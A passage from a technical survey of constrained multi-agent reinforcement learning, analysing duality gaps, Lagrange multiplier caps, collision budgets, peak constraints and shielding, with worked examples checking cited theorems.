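The second part is meant to detect violations, and it measures the violation gᵢ as long as λᵢ + gᵢ does not exceed the cap σ. But once the multiplier λᵢ reaches the cap, P maps λᵢ + gᵢ back to σ, so the second part is zero however large the violation is.

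For example, suppose a team chooses only a speed v, its reward is 10v − v², and the safety limit is v ≤ 2. If a multiplier λ penalizes each unit of speed above the limit, the best speed is 5 − λ/2, so the team slows to 2 only if λ reaches 6. If λ is capped at 4, the team settles at a speed of 3, where the gradient is zero, all copies agree and λ is at its cap. G is then exactly zero, although the team exceeds the limit by 50%. The Slater condition also holds, because the team could choose a speed of 1, which is strictly below the limit.

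An operator can partly check for this by looking at the multipliers. With one constraint per agent, the second part for an agent that violates its limit equals the smaller of the violation and the distance from the agent's multiplier to the cap. A small G therefore means a small violation only if the multipliers are well below the cap. G also averages over agents, so in a team of ten, one agent's violation can be ten times as large as G.

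The Slater condition helps designers choose a cap. If a known safe policy beats every limit by at least ζ, the best multipliers add up to at most

(highest possible return − return of the safe policy) / ζ.

In the example, driving at a speed of 1 earns a return of 9 and leaves a slack of 1, while the highest possible return is 25. The formula gives a cap of 16, which is more than the 6 the task needs. But the theorem only requires that a cap exists, so it also holds with a cap that is too low. The same caution applies to the cap that Dai and colleagues put on their multipliers.

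### Why a single agent has no duality gap

A sufficiently high cap solves the problem in the speed example, but not in every team task. The reason is the duality gap.

A policy's penalized value is its reward minus a nonnegative multiplier times its excess cost, which is its cost minus the safety limit. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes the highest penalized value of any policy as low as possible. The result can't be lower than the reward of the best safe policy, because a safe policy's excess cost is never positive. The duality gap is the difference between the two. In the earlier example of a machine that runs fast or slow, every policy has a penalized value of 0.5 when the multiplier is 1, and the best safe policy also has a reward of 0.5, so the gap is zero.

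Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the problem for a single constrained agent has no duality gap in general. This is because any mixture of two occupancy measures, the tables of time shares that Koppel and colleagues used, is the occupancy measure of some policy. Costs and rewards are both linear in the table's entries, so the problem is still a linear program, and linear programs have no duality gap.

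A method can fail even when the duality gap is zero. The machine example has no gap, yet a primal-dual learner can keep alternating between fast and slow. Lu and colleagues also point out that the zero-gap result assumes an oracle that finds the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, and that the gap is generally not zero when neural networks represent the policies.

### Why a team can have one

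Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that the argument fails for product policies. For agents to choose independently, their occupancy measure ν has to satisfy an additional equation in every state s, for every joint action a and every agent m:

ν(s, a) · ν(s) = ν(s, a₋ₘ) · ν(s, aₘ)

Here ν(s) is the share of time spent in state s, and the factors on the right are the shares of time in which the other agents choose a₋ₘ and in which agent m chooses aₘ.

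The equation is quadratic, and a mixture of two solutions can violate it. With one state and two agents, the equation holds if both agents always choose a or both always choose b. In an equal mixture of these two tables, the share of (a, a) is 1/2, but each agent chooses a with probability 1/2, so the right-hand side is only 1/4. Product policies therefore form a nonconvex set.

Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem and cite work suggesting that it may be NP-complete. The difficulty arises only when there are both constraints and several agents. Without constraints, a team always has a deterministic optimal policy, and every deterministic policy is a product policy. The extra equation disappears when there is only one agent.

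Their Example 1 has a single state and a discount factor of 1/2, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2. As a story, it could involve two robots that can inspect a room only if both go there. There are two rooms. The team earns 1 for each inspection and 0 if the robots go to different rooms. Each room must have a discounted inspection total of at least 1/8, which corresponds to an inspection in one step out of 16. If the robots choose the first room with probabilities p and q, they have to maximise

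2pq + 2(1−p)(1−q), with 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1−p)(1−q) ≥ 1/8.

The best choice is p = q = 1/4, or equally p = q = 3/4, with a total reward of 5/4. With prices λ₁ and λ₂ on missed inspections, the best response is always for both robots to go to whichever room has the higher price. Its priced value is

2 + 2 max(λ₁, λ₂) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8,

which is lowest, at 2, when both prices are zero. The duality gap is therefore 2 − 5/4 = 3/4.

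In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the primal-dual method starts with each room's Lagrange multiplier at zero and sends both robots to the first room. The second room's multiplier then rises and both robots move there, so the first room's multiplier rises and they move back. The method alternates between these two policies forever, and each policy leaves one room without any inspections.

| How the robots choose | Total reward | First room (minimum 0.125) | Second room (minimum 0.125) |
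|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose the first room | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both always choose the second room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Independently, first room with probability 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Independently, each room with probability 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One shared coin toss per step | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Taking turns, starting with the first room | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Smaller gradient steps don't solve the problem. The policy p = q = 1/4 is stationary but unstable when λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0. If both robots choose the first room slightly more often, each robot's gradient step makes it choose that room more often still. A short calculation shows that gradient steps move away from this point however fast the multipliers change.

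A higher cap doesn't rule out unsafe stationary points either. Suppose the cap is 100, the second room's multiplier has reached it, and the first room's multiplier is zero. Once each robot chooses the first room more than about 99% of the time, a robot that switches to the second room on its own is almost always there without its partner, so both gradients still point towards the first room. As the probabilities approach 100%, the gradients of a standard softmax policy shrink to zero. Lu and colleagues' measure then also approaches zero, even though nobody inspects the second room.

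### What the theorems still guarantee

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers a primal-dual method that finds a nearly optimal policy for the current Lagrange multipliers in every iteration. Under the Slater condition, the reward of a randomly chosen iterate falls short of the best safe product policy's by at most O(1/√T) after T iterations. The bound on that iterate's constraint violations, each weighted by the cap on the corresponding multiplier, approaches 2Δ at the same rate, where Δ is the duality gap.

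The requirement in each iteration is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues say existing methods can solve these unconstrained problems to any precision, but gradient learners can get stuck at half the best reward, as in the two-agent game at the beginning. The method's caps also depend on Δ, which an operator is unlikely to know.

As printed, the bound on violations also seems too strong, because Example 1 contradicts it. The largest slack the robots can have in both rooms at once is 3/8, and the theorem's formula then sets both caps to about 14.7. Every iterate misses one room's minimum by 1/8, which gives a weighted violation of 1.83. But the bound tends to 2Δ = 1.5 and falls below 1.83 after about 7.5 million iterations. The proof compares the multipliers with a fixed alternative, but then chooses a different one for each iterate. This argument does support a bound on how far the safety totals,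 *averaged over training*, miss their minimums. In Example 1 the averaged totals meet their minimums, but the robots can achieve those averages only by correlating their choices.

Chen and colleagues also propose what they call a primal algorithm, which doesn't use multipliers. In each iteration, it checks the constraints in random order. If it finds one that the current policy violates by more than a tolerance, all agents improve that safety total. Otherwise, they improve the reward. Each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by exp(αQ), where Q is the action's estimated value given the other agents' current policies, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

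Theorem 3 bounds this method's reward loss and its constraint violations. Both bounds shrink like 1/√T, except for a term of order ζ/(1−γ)² that takes the place of the duality gap. Here ζ is the *advantage gap*, the largest difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the separate advantages of each agent's part in it. It is zero only if the values split into separate contributions from each agent, so it is large in tasks that need close coordination. At γ = 0.99, ζ is multiplied by 10,000, so an advantage gap of 0.01 gives an error term of about 100, as large as the highest possible return.

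The method can work well even when this bound is useless. In Example 1, the advantage gap for the reward is at least 2, so the error term is at least 8, while the highest return is only 2. By Theorem 4, the method still gets close to p = q = 1/4 and satisfies both constraints, provided the robots start in a certain region around that point and aim for slightly more than the minimum. With a step size of 0.001, the theorem guarantees this after about 51,000 iterations. In the simulations, the policies became safe after about 2,500.

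Example 2 reverses the outcome. The robots earn both reward and safety by going to the first room together, but only safety by going to the second room together. Their safety total must be at least 1.8 out of 2. The primal-dual method maximises the reward first and finds the best policy in one iteration. The primal algorithm fails if p + q = 1 at the start. For example, if p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, each robot moves toward the room where the other is more likely to be. As a result, p and q approach 1/2 from opposite sides, and the safety total never exceeds 1.

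Any deviation of p + q from 1 grows over time, so noisy estimates would probably move the robots out of this failure. But the obvious starting policy, in which both robots choose each room with equal probability, satisfies p + q = 1 exactly. In Example 1, by contrast, the primal-dual method fails for any initial Lagrange multipliers.

### Coins and clocks

A shared coin removes the gap. If the robots toss one coin per step and both follow it, they earn 2 and inspect both rooms often enough. They can load the same list of random numbers beforehand, so they don't need to communicate while they work. More generally, agents with enough shared randomness can follow any joint policy that a central controller could. The set of policies is then convex again, and the zero-gap result for one agent applies to the team.

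The agents must stay synchronized. Suppose two vehicles use identical lists of coin flips to decide which one enters a junction at each step. If one vehicle's list slips by a single entry, both enter in a quarter of the steps.

A shared clock can close the gap in Example 1 without randomness. The gap exists only because each robot's policy depends on the state alone and the state never changes. If the robots alternate between the rooms, they also earn 2 and satisfy both constraints. Adding one bit to the state to mark odd and even steps is enough to represent this policy. The learning method still has to find it, though, because going to the first room at every step earns just as much.

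Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, make the much more general claim that the gap is zero for teams with partial observations, even without shared randomness, as long as costs are bounded and each agent has finitely many actions. Their policies may depend on time and past observations, so Example 1 doesn't contradict this claim, but a task with only one decision does contradict it, because the agents have no time to take turns.

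*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives such a task. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2. They earn 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 otherwise. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2. In the best independent policy, each agent chooses action 2 with probability 0.71, and they earn about 3.09 on average. The dual value is 3.5, with a Lagrange multiplier of 1. Two independent policies maximize the Lagrangian at that multiplier. In one, both agents always choose action 1, which is safe and earns 3. In the other, both always choose action 2, which incurs twice the permitted cost.

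The task could be made to fit Khan and Subramanian's model by having it end in a state with no further rewards or costs. Their assumptions would then hold, but the gap would still be about 0.41. The counterexample's arithmetic is easy to check, so their theorem probably needs an additional condition, such as shared randomness.

### Constrained potential games

Alatur and colleagues avoid the duality gap by seeking a Nash policy, a weaker goal than the best safe policy. Under a Nash policy, no agent can gain by switching alone to another policy that keeps the team within its limits. The analysis covers potential games, in which a single function gives how much each agent gains or loses by changing its own policy. Teams with a shared reward are a special case.

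Their algorithm starts from a joint policy that is already safe. In each round, every agent computes its best policy within the safety constraints, holding the other agents' policies fixed. Only the agent with the largest improvement then changes its policy, and the algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. Because the other policies are fixed, each computation is a constrained problem for a single agent and has no duality gap. If the agents know the environment, every joint policy along the way is safe.

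If the agents have to learn the environment, the number of samples they need grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the Slater slack, so halving the slack quadruples it. This bound assumes a simulator. Alatur and colleagues also prove a bound for safe exploration without a simulator, under additional assumptions.

This approach requires the agents to agree on whose turn it is to change, and a Nash policy can earn much less reward than the best policy. In Example 1, if both robots start by choosing each room with equal probability, neither can improve the reward alone, so the algorithm stops at once with a safe policy that earns 1 instead of 1.25. Many operators would accept that loss, certainly over a method whose policies all leave one room uninspected.

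*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) uses a sequence of subproblems, each of which penalises moving far from the current policy. When the steps become small, the team is close to a constrained Nash policy. A safety margin makes the policies satisfy the limits exactly instead of approximately. This guarantee requires the Slater condition to hold for every subproblem, whatever policy it starts from.

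### A shared price for a shared limit

In Safe Dec-PG, each agent has its own limits and keeps its own multipliers. A limit on the team's average cost needs a multiplier common to all agents, although no agent knows the team's total cost. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, extend the 2018 actor-critic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues to this case. Each agent keeps a local estimate of every multiplier, and Kahe and Kebriaei prove that these estimates reach consensus and that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium. Dai and colleagues object to sharing multipliers with the whole team, because the learned values could reveal private information about individual agents.

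The method inherits most of the 2018 assumptions, including ergodicity under every policy, so permanent accidents break this theorem too.

Kahe and Kebriaei concede that the duality gap can be positive, but they solve the dual problem because it is easier to distribute. They then analyse how far the equilibrium can be from the exact solution. One source of error is that parameterized policies can only approximate the policies the agents need. They show that in the worst case these errors add up across the team. If each of ten agents can match any policy to within 0.01, the joint policy may be off by 0.1.

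Later work has found a duality gap even for a single agent. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers an agent that knows the transition probabilities only to within a range and must plan for the worst case. In its example, the gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A shared coin would not close this gap, because independent choices do not cause it.

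### When the Slater condition fails

If no safe policy exists, a primal-dual method has no feasible solution to converge to. Suppose the cost limit is 5 but every policy costs at least 6. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by at least 0.1 per iteration, so it is at least 1,000 after 10,000 iterations, and the reward has less and less influence on the agents' updates. If the multiplier is capped, it stops rising at the cap, and the method may converge to an unsafe policy. An unsafe result could also mean that the cap is too low or the team is stuck. Khan and Subramanian adopt the convention that every policy counts as optimal if none is safe, so a guarantee of optimality under this convention does not guarantee safety.

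Requiring agents to choose independently can also rule out safe policies. Suppose exactly one of two robots must be on guard in at least 90% of the steps, and each must rest in at least 40% of them. If the robots choose independently with fixed probabilities, exactly one is on guard at most 60% of the time, so no product policy is safe. If they take turns, exactly one is always on guard and each rests half of the time.

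A limit of zero on a cost that can't be negative violates the Slater condition, because no policy can stay strictly below the limit. There may then be no finite Lagrange multiplier that enforces it. Suppose two identical robots share one policy, each enters a narrow corridor with probability p, and they collide if both enter. If the reward is p and the collision cost is p², the best p for a multiplier λ is 1/(2λ), which is above zero for every finite λ. Even with a multiplier of 100, each robot enters 0.5% of the time, and they collide about once in 40,000 attempts.

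A small positive slack keeps the multiplier finite but can make it very large. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the cap on the multiplier is 100 if the slack is 1 and 10,000 if it is 0.01. The bounds on training time grow even faster as the slack shrinks. With one constraint, a slack of 1 and no duality gap, Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 guarantees a reward within 1 of the best, out of a possible 100, only after about 10 billion iterations, each of which solves a complete unconstrained problem for the team. With a slack of 0.1, the number of iterations rises to about a trillion.

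In many tasks, a safe policy exists but the agents don't know one. The Slater condition then holds and the theorems apply, but designers don't know the slack, so they can't use it to choose a cap, and the algorithm of Alatur and colleagues has no known safe policy to start from. Sometimes parking all the robots is an obvious safe policy. If parking them causes no collisions and the limit is 5, it gives a slack of 5. Parking them doesn't work where safety requires action, as in the inspection task.

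To look for a safe policy, designers can first train the agents to minimise costs and ignore rewards. If the costs fall below the limits, the agents have a safe starting policy. If they don't, a safe policy may still exist that training failed to find. In a small task with a known model, a linear program can determine whether any joint policy meets all the limits, including policies that need shared randomness. If none does, the designers have to relax the limits or change the task. If one does but the agents can't find a safe product policy, they may need shared randomness or a clock.

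## If every assumption holds, how safe is the learned team?

Suppose every agent sees the full state, every message arrives, and training ends with a policy that meets its constraint. Whether the team is safe still depends on what the constraint limits. People use "safe" for at least four requirements:

- The expected cumulative cost stays within a budget.
- The probability that a run breaks a limit stays below some level, such as one in a thousand.
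- A limit holds at every step of every run. This is called a peak constraint.
- The agents break no limit while they are still learning.

The constrained convergence theorems discussed so far concern the first requirement, and most guarantee it only approximately. A few, such as Alatur and colleagues' theorem, also show that each policy stays within its limits during training, but those limits again apply to expected costs.

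### What a collision budget allows

Suppose an operator uses a discount factor of 0.99 and caps the expected discounted number of collisions at 1. If a team collides with probability p at each step, its expected discounted total is p + 0.99p + 0.99²p + … = 100p. The team can therefore meet the limit with p as high as 0.01, an average of 100 collisions in 10,000 steps. A team that collides once, at the first step, and never again also meets the limit.

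| Behaviour | Expected discounted collisions | Expected collisions in 10,000 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collision at the first step, then none | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A 1% chance of a collision at each step | 1 | 100 | almost 100% |
| Collisions at every step in 1% of runs, none in the rest | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| No collisions for 460 steps, then one at every step | 0.98 | 9,540 | 100% |

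A limit of 0.01 on the long-run average number of collisions per step would rule out the last team, but the other three would pass.

A smaller budget can also limit the probability of an accident. The chance of at least one collision is never more than the expected number of collisions, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 per run keeps that chance at or below 1%. With discounting, late collisions add very little to the total, so guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% over 1,000 steps would require a discounted budget of about 0.0000004.

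Designers can instead add a flag to the state that records whether a collision has happened, and assign a cost of 1 to the first collision only. Without discounting, the expected cost of a run equals the probability of a collision. But the flag never switches back, so the Markov chain is no longer ergodic unless the environment resets. If the limit on the collision probability is 0.001, the slack in the Slater condition is at most 0.001, so the Lagrange multiplier may need a very high cap.

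### A limit at every step

A peak constraint is stricter still, because it allows no violations. The 2018 theorems require a policy to give every action a positive probability, and such a policy can't satisfy a peak constraint if it ever reaches a state where some action breaks the limit.

In *DePAint*, Hassan, Wadith and colleagues (2023) propose a decentralized method that handles peak and average constraints together. Each agent has one safety signal that must never fall below a floor (the peak constraint) and a second whose expected discounted total must reach a minimum (the average constraint). The method subtracts a number M from the second signal whenever the first is below its floor. M must be greater than the largest amount by which the second signal's total can exceed its minimum. They argue that breaking the peak constraint then always breaks the average constraint too.

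This is true if the violation is certain to happen at the first step, but not if it is rare or late. The penalty then turns the peak constraint into another budget, which limits expected discounted violations but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the minimum is 10, the highest possible total is 110 and M is 101. A policy with a total of 60 before penalties has 50 to spare, so it can have about 0.5 expected discounted violations and still meet the minimum. At γ = 0.99, that is about one violation every 200 steps. Raising M to 10,100 reduces this to one every 20,000 steps, but makes the learning signal noisier.

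Averaging across agents also weakens the average constraints. Each agent has its own constraint, but the agents average their multipliers and track the team's average surplus. If two agents each need a total of 10 and have 15 and 5, the average surplus is zero and the multipliers stop rising, even though the second agent has only half of what it needs.

The theorem in *DePAint* states that N agents need on the order of 1/(Nε³) samples to reach a point that is stationary to within ε. It assumes that returns change smoothly with the parameters, the graph is connected, and the importance weights, which correct for changes in the policy, have bounded variance. The proof takes its rate from an earlier result on decentralized policy gradients without constraints, and doesn't show that the rate still holds when the constraint multipliers are also updated.

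The experiments used two to five agents, three network shapes and five random seeds. In one task, agents had to reach their landmarks, and a peak constraint required them to stay inside a box. With four and five agents, the method earned more reward than CMIX, a centralized method for the same two kinds of constraint. Hassan and colleagues report rewards and average safety totals but not how often agents left the box, so the results don't show whether the peak constraint held.

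### Which policy the guarantee covers

Operators usually deploy the last policy from training, but many of the guarantees discussed so far cover a different one. The guarantee from Lu and colleagues covers a random iterate, the one from Koppel and colleagues covers an average over training, and the one from Dai and colleagues covers a good policy without identifying which one it is.

Suppose training produces 10,000 policies that exceed a cost limit by 0.1 on average. The first 9,000 might meet the limit exactly while the last 1,000 exceed it by 1. A policy picked at random then has a 10% chance of being unsafe, but an operator who deploys the last policy is certain to deploy an unsafe one.

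One remedy is to save several randomly chosen policies and test them. In this example, the chance that five independent picks are all unsafe is one in 100,000. But if the limit concerns rare accidents, each test needs many runs.

A guarantee for an average can apply to a mixture, where the team picks one of the training policies at the start of each run. Some runs may then use a policy that always exceeds the budget, like the third team in the table. The agents must also all pick the same policy. In Chen and colleagues' room-inspection example, training alternates between the two rooms, so robots that picked separately would go to different rooms in half of the runs.

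### Why the multipliers oscillate

The earlier example of a machine that runs fast or slow shows where the oscillation comes from. Let x be the probability of running fast, which earns 1 and costs 1, and let the cost limit be 0.5. The penalized reward is x − λ(x − 0.5), and gradient steps of size η give

x ← x + η(1 − λ)

λ ← λ + η(x − 0.5).

The solution is x = 0.5 and λ = 1. If x is too high, λ rises, and once λ exceeds 1, x starts to fall. But λ keeps rising until x is back at 0.5. By then λ is too high, so x falls past 0.5. The pair (x, λ) circles the solution, and each update multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + η²).

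With η = 0.1, one circuit takes about 63 updates, and the distance doubles about every 139 updates. A machine that starts at x = 0.6 and λ = 1 reaches the limits of x after about 320 updates and from then on swings between always slow and always fast. Over a full circuit, x still averages about 0.5, which is why guarantees for averages are easier to prove.

The pair keeps circling because the penalized reward is linear in both x and λ, so nothing damps the motion. Pulling the multiplier toward zero, as Safe Dec-PG does, damps it. If the second update becomes λ ← λ + η(x − 0.5 − μλ), with η = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the pair's distance from its resting point halves about every 1,540 updates. But the machine settles at x = 0.6, which exceeds the limit by 0.1. A designer who knows this can tighten the limit in the update to 0.4 so that the machine settles at 0.5.

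A last-iterate theorem, like the one Lu, Lin and colleagues prove for a single agent, bounds the error of the final policy, so the operator can deploy that policy without mixing or choosing among earlier ones. But damping the multipliers is not enough for every team. In the room-inspection example, the best response to any multipliers neglects one room, so the final policy would be unsafe even if the multipliers converged.

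### Letting the multipliers cycle

If each policy is unsafe on its own but cycling through them is safe on average, the team can keep cycling after training. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to N robots that patrol M regions, where M is larger than N. At least one robot must be in region m for a share cₘ of the time.

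Ordinary primal-dual training fails here because several regions have the same weight at the best multipliers, so a policy that always neglects one of them scores as well as one that visits them all. Averaging doesn't solve this, because the usual argument for it applies only to convex problems, and this one isn't convex.

The robots instead train with the multipliers as an extra input to their policies. Each training episode uses randomly chosen multipliers, so the robots learn what to do at any set of prices. After deployment the policies stay fixed, but the multipliers change every T₀ steps:

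λ ← [(1 − α)λ + η(c − r̄)]₊

For each region, r̄ is the share of the last T₀ steps in which at least one robot was there, and the brackets set negative values to zero. A neglected region's multiplier rises until a robot goes there. The guarantee therefore covers the team's behaviour over the whole cycle, not any single policy within it.

Each robot knows only its own position, so the robots must tell one another which regions they have covered. For each region and step, a robot stores one bit, which is 1 if it was in that region at that step. It sends these bits to other robots, and a robot that receives a 1 changes its own bit for that region and step to 1. A lost message can only make a region look more neglected than it is, which leads to extra visits there and may take robots away from other regions. A false 1 is more dangerous because it spreads through the team and no later message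 can cancel it.

The factor 1 − α keeps the robots' copies of the multipliers from drifting apart when messages are late. It also limits how urgent a neglected region can become, because the multiplier for a region that nobody visits never exceeds ηcₘ/α. With the experiment's settings, η = 0.5 and α = 0.01, this maximum is 5 for a region that needs a robot 10% of the time and 30 for one that needs a robot 60% of the time.

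The theorem guarantees that, with probability one, each region's long-run share is at least cₘ − √(αM). This is stronger than a limit on an expectation, because it rules out a team that fails throughout 1% of its runs. It requires the following:

- A robot can stay in any region for as long as necessary.
- Each cₘ is below 1, and together they add up to at most N − 1.
- The trained policies are close to the best ones, and the regions' shares change by at most L per unit change in the multipliers.
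- Each link works with the same probability p at each step, independently of everything else.
- α is at least ηDML/(pT₀δ), where D is the largest number of links between two robots and δ is at most 1 minus the largest cₘ.

Agorio and colleagues simulated five robots and six regions on a university floor, with required shares from 0.1 to 0.6 and T₀ = 100. The robots met all six requirements in each of five runs of 40,000 steps. The theorem guarantees much less, because it allows each share to fall short of its requirement by √(αM), which is about 0.245 at these settings. The robots could therefore never visit the regions with requirements of 0.1 and 0.2 and still satisfy the theorem's bound, and a requirement of 0.6 guarantees a share of only 0.355.

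Agorio and colleagues suggest tightening the requirements to compensate for this error. Raising each by 0.245 increases their sum from 2.1 to 3.57, still below the limit of 4. But the largest requirement is then 0.845, so δ is at most 0.155, and α = 0.01 is large enough only if L is below about 0.05, even if all the robots can always communicate. A neural policy that sends a robot to another region after a small price change could easily exceed this bound on L.

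The simulated links also depended on the robots' positions, which the theorem doesn't allow. Robots could communicate if they had a line of sight or were within a certain range. At ranges below about 4 metres, at least one region missed its requirement.

A long-run share doesn't limit the gaps between visits either. A region with a requirement of 0.1 could go unvisited for a million steps if the robots made up for it later. For a patrol that looks for fires, the longest gap probably matters more than the share.

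### Agents that share only a budget

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) also makes the multiplier an input to each policy, but for a simpler team in which no agent can affect another's state and the team's rewards and costs are sums of individual ones. Independent choices then cause no duality gap, because the team's cost depends only on how each agent divides its own time among states and actions. The agents can also train separately. After deployment, each agent raises its multiplier when it uses more than its equal share of the budget, lowers it when it uses less, and takes a consensus step with its neighbours.

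These assumptions exclude collisions between agents, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover navigation in a shared workspace. Their example is a group of buildings with solar panels and batteries that must keep their average use of grid electricity below 27% of peak demand.

In ten runs with seven buildings, average use was 44.89 kWh, below the limit of 47.14 kWh. Energy costs were within 0.2% of those with a central multiplier. Without the consensus step, the buildings stayed below the limit only by postponing more and more of their demand. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained policies with 414 fixed pairs of multipliers, with one multiplier for the grid limit and one for postponed demand. Only seven pairs gave feasible behaviour. The consensus method ran with up to 1,000 agents.

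The bound on violations is much weaker than these results. One of its terms is the product of the number of agents, the error in the multiplier, and the agents' sensitivity to the multiplier, which was up to 8.44 kWh per unit. The multiplier settled at 1.49, compared with 2.11 for the central version. If 2.11 is correct, this term alone is about 37 kWh, so the bound would allow average use of about 84 kWh.

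The consensus step may explain part of the difference between the two multipliers. It gives each building a weight proportional to its number of neighbours, which breaks the column condition from the 2018 theorem. Suppose one building is linked to three others that have no other links. The first gets a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If the first uses 0 kWh and the others 10 kWh each, the weighted average is 5 kWh, but the true average is 7.5. With a limit of 6 kWh per building, the multiplier would fall even though the group exceeded its budget by 25%.

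A limit on average demand also allows short spikes. Buildings that draw 100% of peak demand for six hours a day and 2% for the rest average 26.5%. That meets the limit, but the six hours at peak could still overload a transformer. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that average limits suit problems where short spikes are acceptable. They describe Safe Dec-PG and the deep method MACPO as enforcing safety at each step, but these methods, too, limit expected totals.

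### Accidents during training

A primal-dual method often starts with its multipliers at zero, so at first it ignores the constraints. Suppose the budget is 5, the policies cost at most 8 during training, the step size is 0.1, and the multiplier must reach 6 before the policies meet the budget. The multiplier rises by at most 0.3 per iteration, so the team exceeds its budget for at least 20 iterations. If each iteration uses 100 runs with real robots, the robots make at least 2,000 runs under policies that exceed the budget.

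Some theorems bound the total violation during learning. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study two players with opposite goals who share a cost limit. Each player has its own state, which the other can't affect, and neither initially knows the transition probabilities. The Slater condition must also hold.

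Ding and colleagues bound both the regret, which measures how far the players are from an equilibrium of the game, and the violation, which is the sum over all episodes of the cost minus the limit, or zero if that sum is negative. With high probability, both are at most of the order of

(|X| + |Y|) · L · √(T(|A| + |B|)),

where T is the number of episodes, L is the number of steps in each, |X| and |Y| are the players' numbers of states, and |A| and |B| are their numbers of actions.

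For example, suppose each player has ten states and two actions, and an episode has ten steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 400√T. Each player's cost is at most 1 per step, so the two players' total cost over an episode is at most 20. If the limit is 10, no episode can exceed it by more than 10.

| Episodes | Bound on the total violation | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 16,000 | 10 |
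| 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.4 |
| 16,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 0.1 |

Such a bound is called sublinear because it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation therefore falls toward zero, but the total violation it allows keeps growing. In this example, the players could break the limit by the largest possible amount in each of the first 1,600 episodes. If an early accident destroys a robot, there may be no later episodes to bring the average down.

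The definition also lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. If the players' costs alternate between 0 and 20, the total violation after any even number of episodes is zero, even though the cost is twice the limit in half of the episodes. A stricter measure would add up only the amounts above the limit.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a team. With one player's behaviour fixed, the reward is linear in the other's occupancy measure, and one player minimises the reward while the other maximises it, so methods for finding equilibria work well. Two teammates would maximise the same reward and could get stuck at a poor solution, as in the two-agent game at the beginning.

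Ding and colleagues' bound doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. Even the policies from Alatur and colleagues' algorithm limit only expected costs, so they can still cause an accident in a particular run. An operator who can't accept a single accident during training needs a mechanism, such as a shield, that checks each action before the agents take it.

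## Which safety guarantees are available without these assumptions?

The guarantees discussed so far depend on the policies the agents learn. Designers can instead restrict what the agents may do at each step, so that even untrained agents can choose only safe actions. Safety then depends mainly on a correct description of what can happen next, and doesn't require convergence, an ergodic chain, bounded rewards or a Slater condition.

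### Shields

A shield removes unsafe actions before the agents choose. To build one, designers need a safety rule, such as "two robots never collide", and a model of which states can follow each joint action. The model doesn't need to include probabilities.

An algorithm starts with all the states that obey the rule. It repeatedly removes any state where no joint action guarantees that the next state is also in the set, until there are none left to remove. The shield then permits only joint actions whose possible next states all lie in the final set.

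Suppose robots A and B wait at opposite ends of a one-lane corridor with three cells. A robot that enters moves one cell per step and can't stop or turn round until it leaves at the far end, where there is room to pass. If A is in the first cell and B is in the third, they will collide in the middle cell at the next step. The algorithm therefore discards this state, and the shield never lets both robots enter at once. The shield also keeps B out until A has reached the last cell, so one robot can enter every three steps and the team can make 200 crossings in 600 steps.

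A shield can also help meet the assumptions of the convergence theorems. Learners restricted to permitted actions can take each one with positive probability without wrecking a vehicle. The states they can reach may then form an ergodic chain, although designers would still have to check this.

The guarantee doesn't account for how likely an event is. If the model includes a one-in-a-billion chance that a waiting robot's brakes fail and it rolls into the corridor at the wrong moment, the algorithm may discard every state, and no shield exists. If the designers leave the brake failure out, the proof doesn't cover it. With a cost budget, they can at least weigh such a risk against the reward.

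### Masks that rely on promises

The corridor shield controls both robots together. In a decentralized team, each robot needs its own mask, and the simplest kind permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other robots do. Entering the corridor is safe for either robot only if the other waits, so both masks permit only waiting. This prevents collisions, but it also prevents the robots from delivering anything.

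*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this by letting each agent rely on the others to meet their obligations. A contract gives each agent one obligation, written in a logic with operators such as "always" and "next". In the corridor, A's obligation could be to enter only at steps 0, 6, 12 and so on, and B's to enter only at steps 3, 9, 15 and so on. A's mask can then permit A to enter at step 6, because B's mask forbids B from entering at that step. If both robots always have something to carry, they make 200 crossings in 600 steps, as many as with the central shield.

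An algorithm certifies a contract by checking two conditions before training:

- The obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
- From the starting state, each agent can always have a mask with at least one action in it, such that every combination of permitted actions keeps all the obligations.

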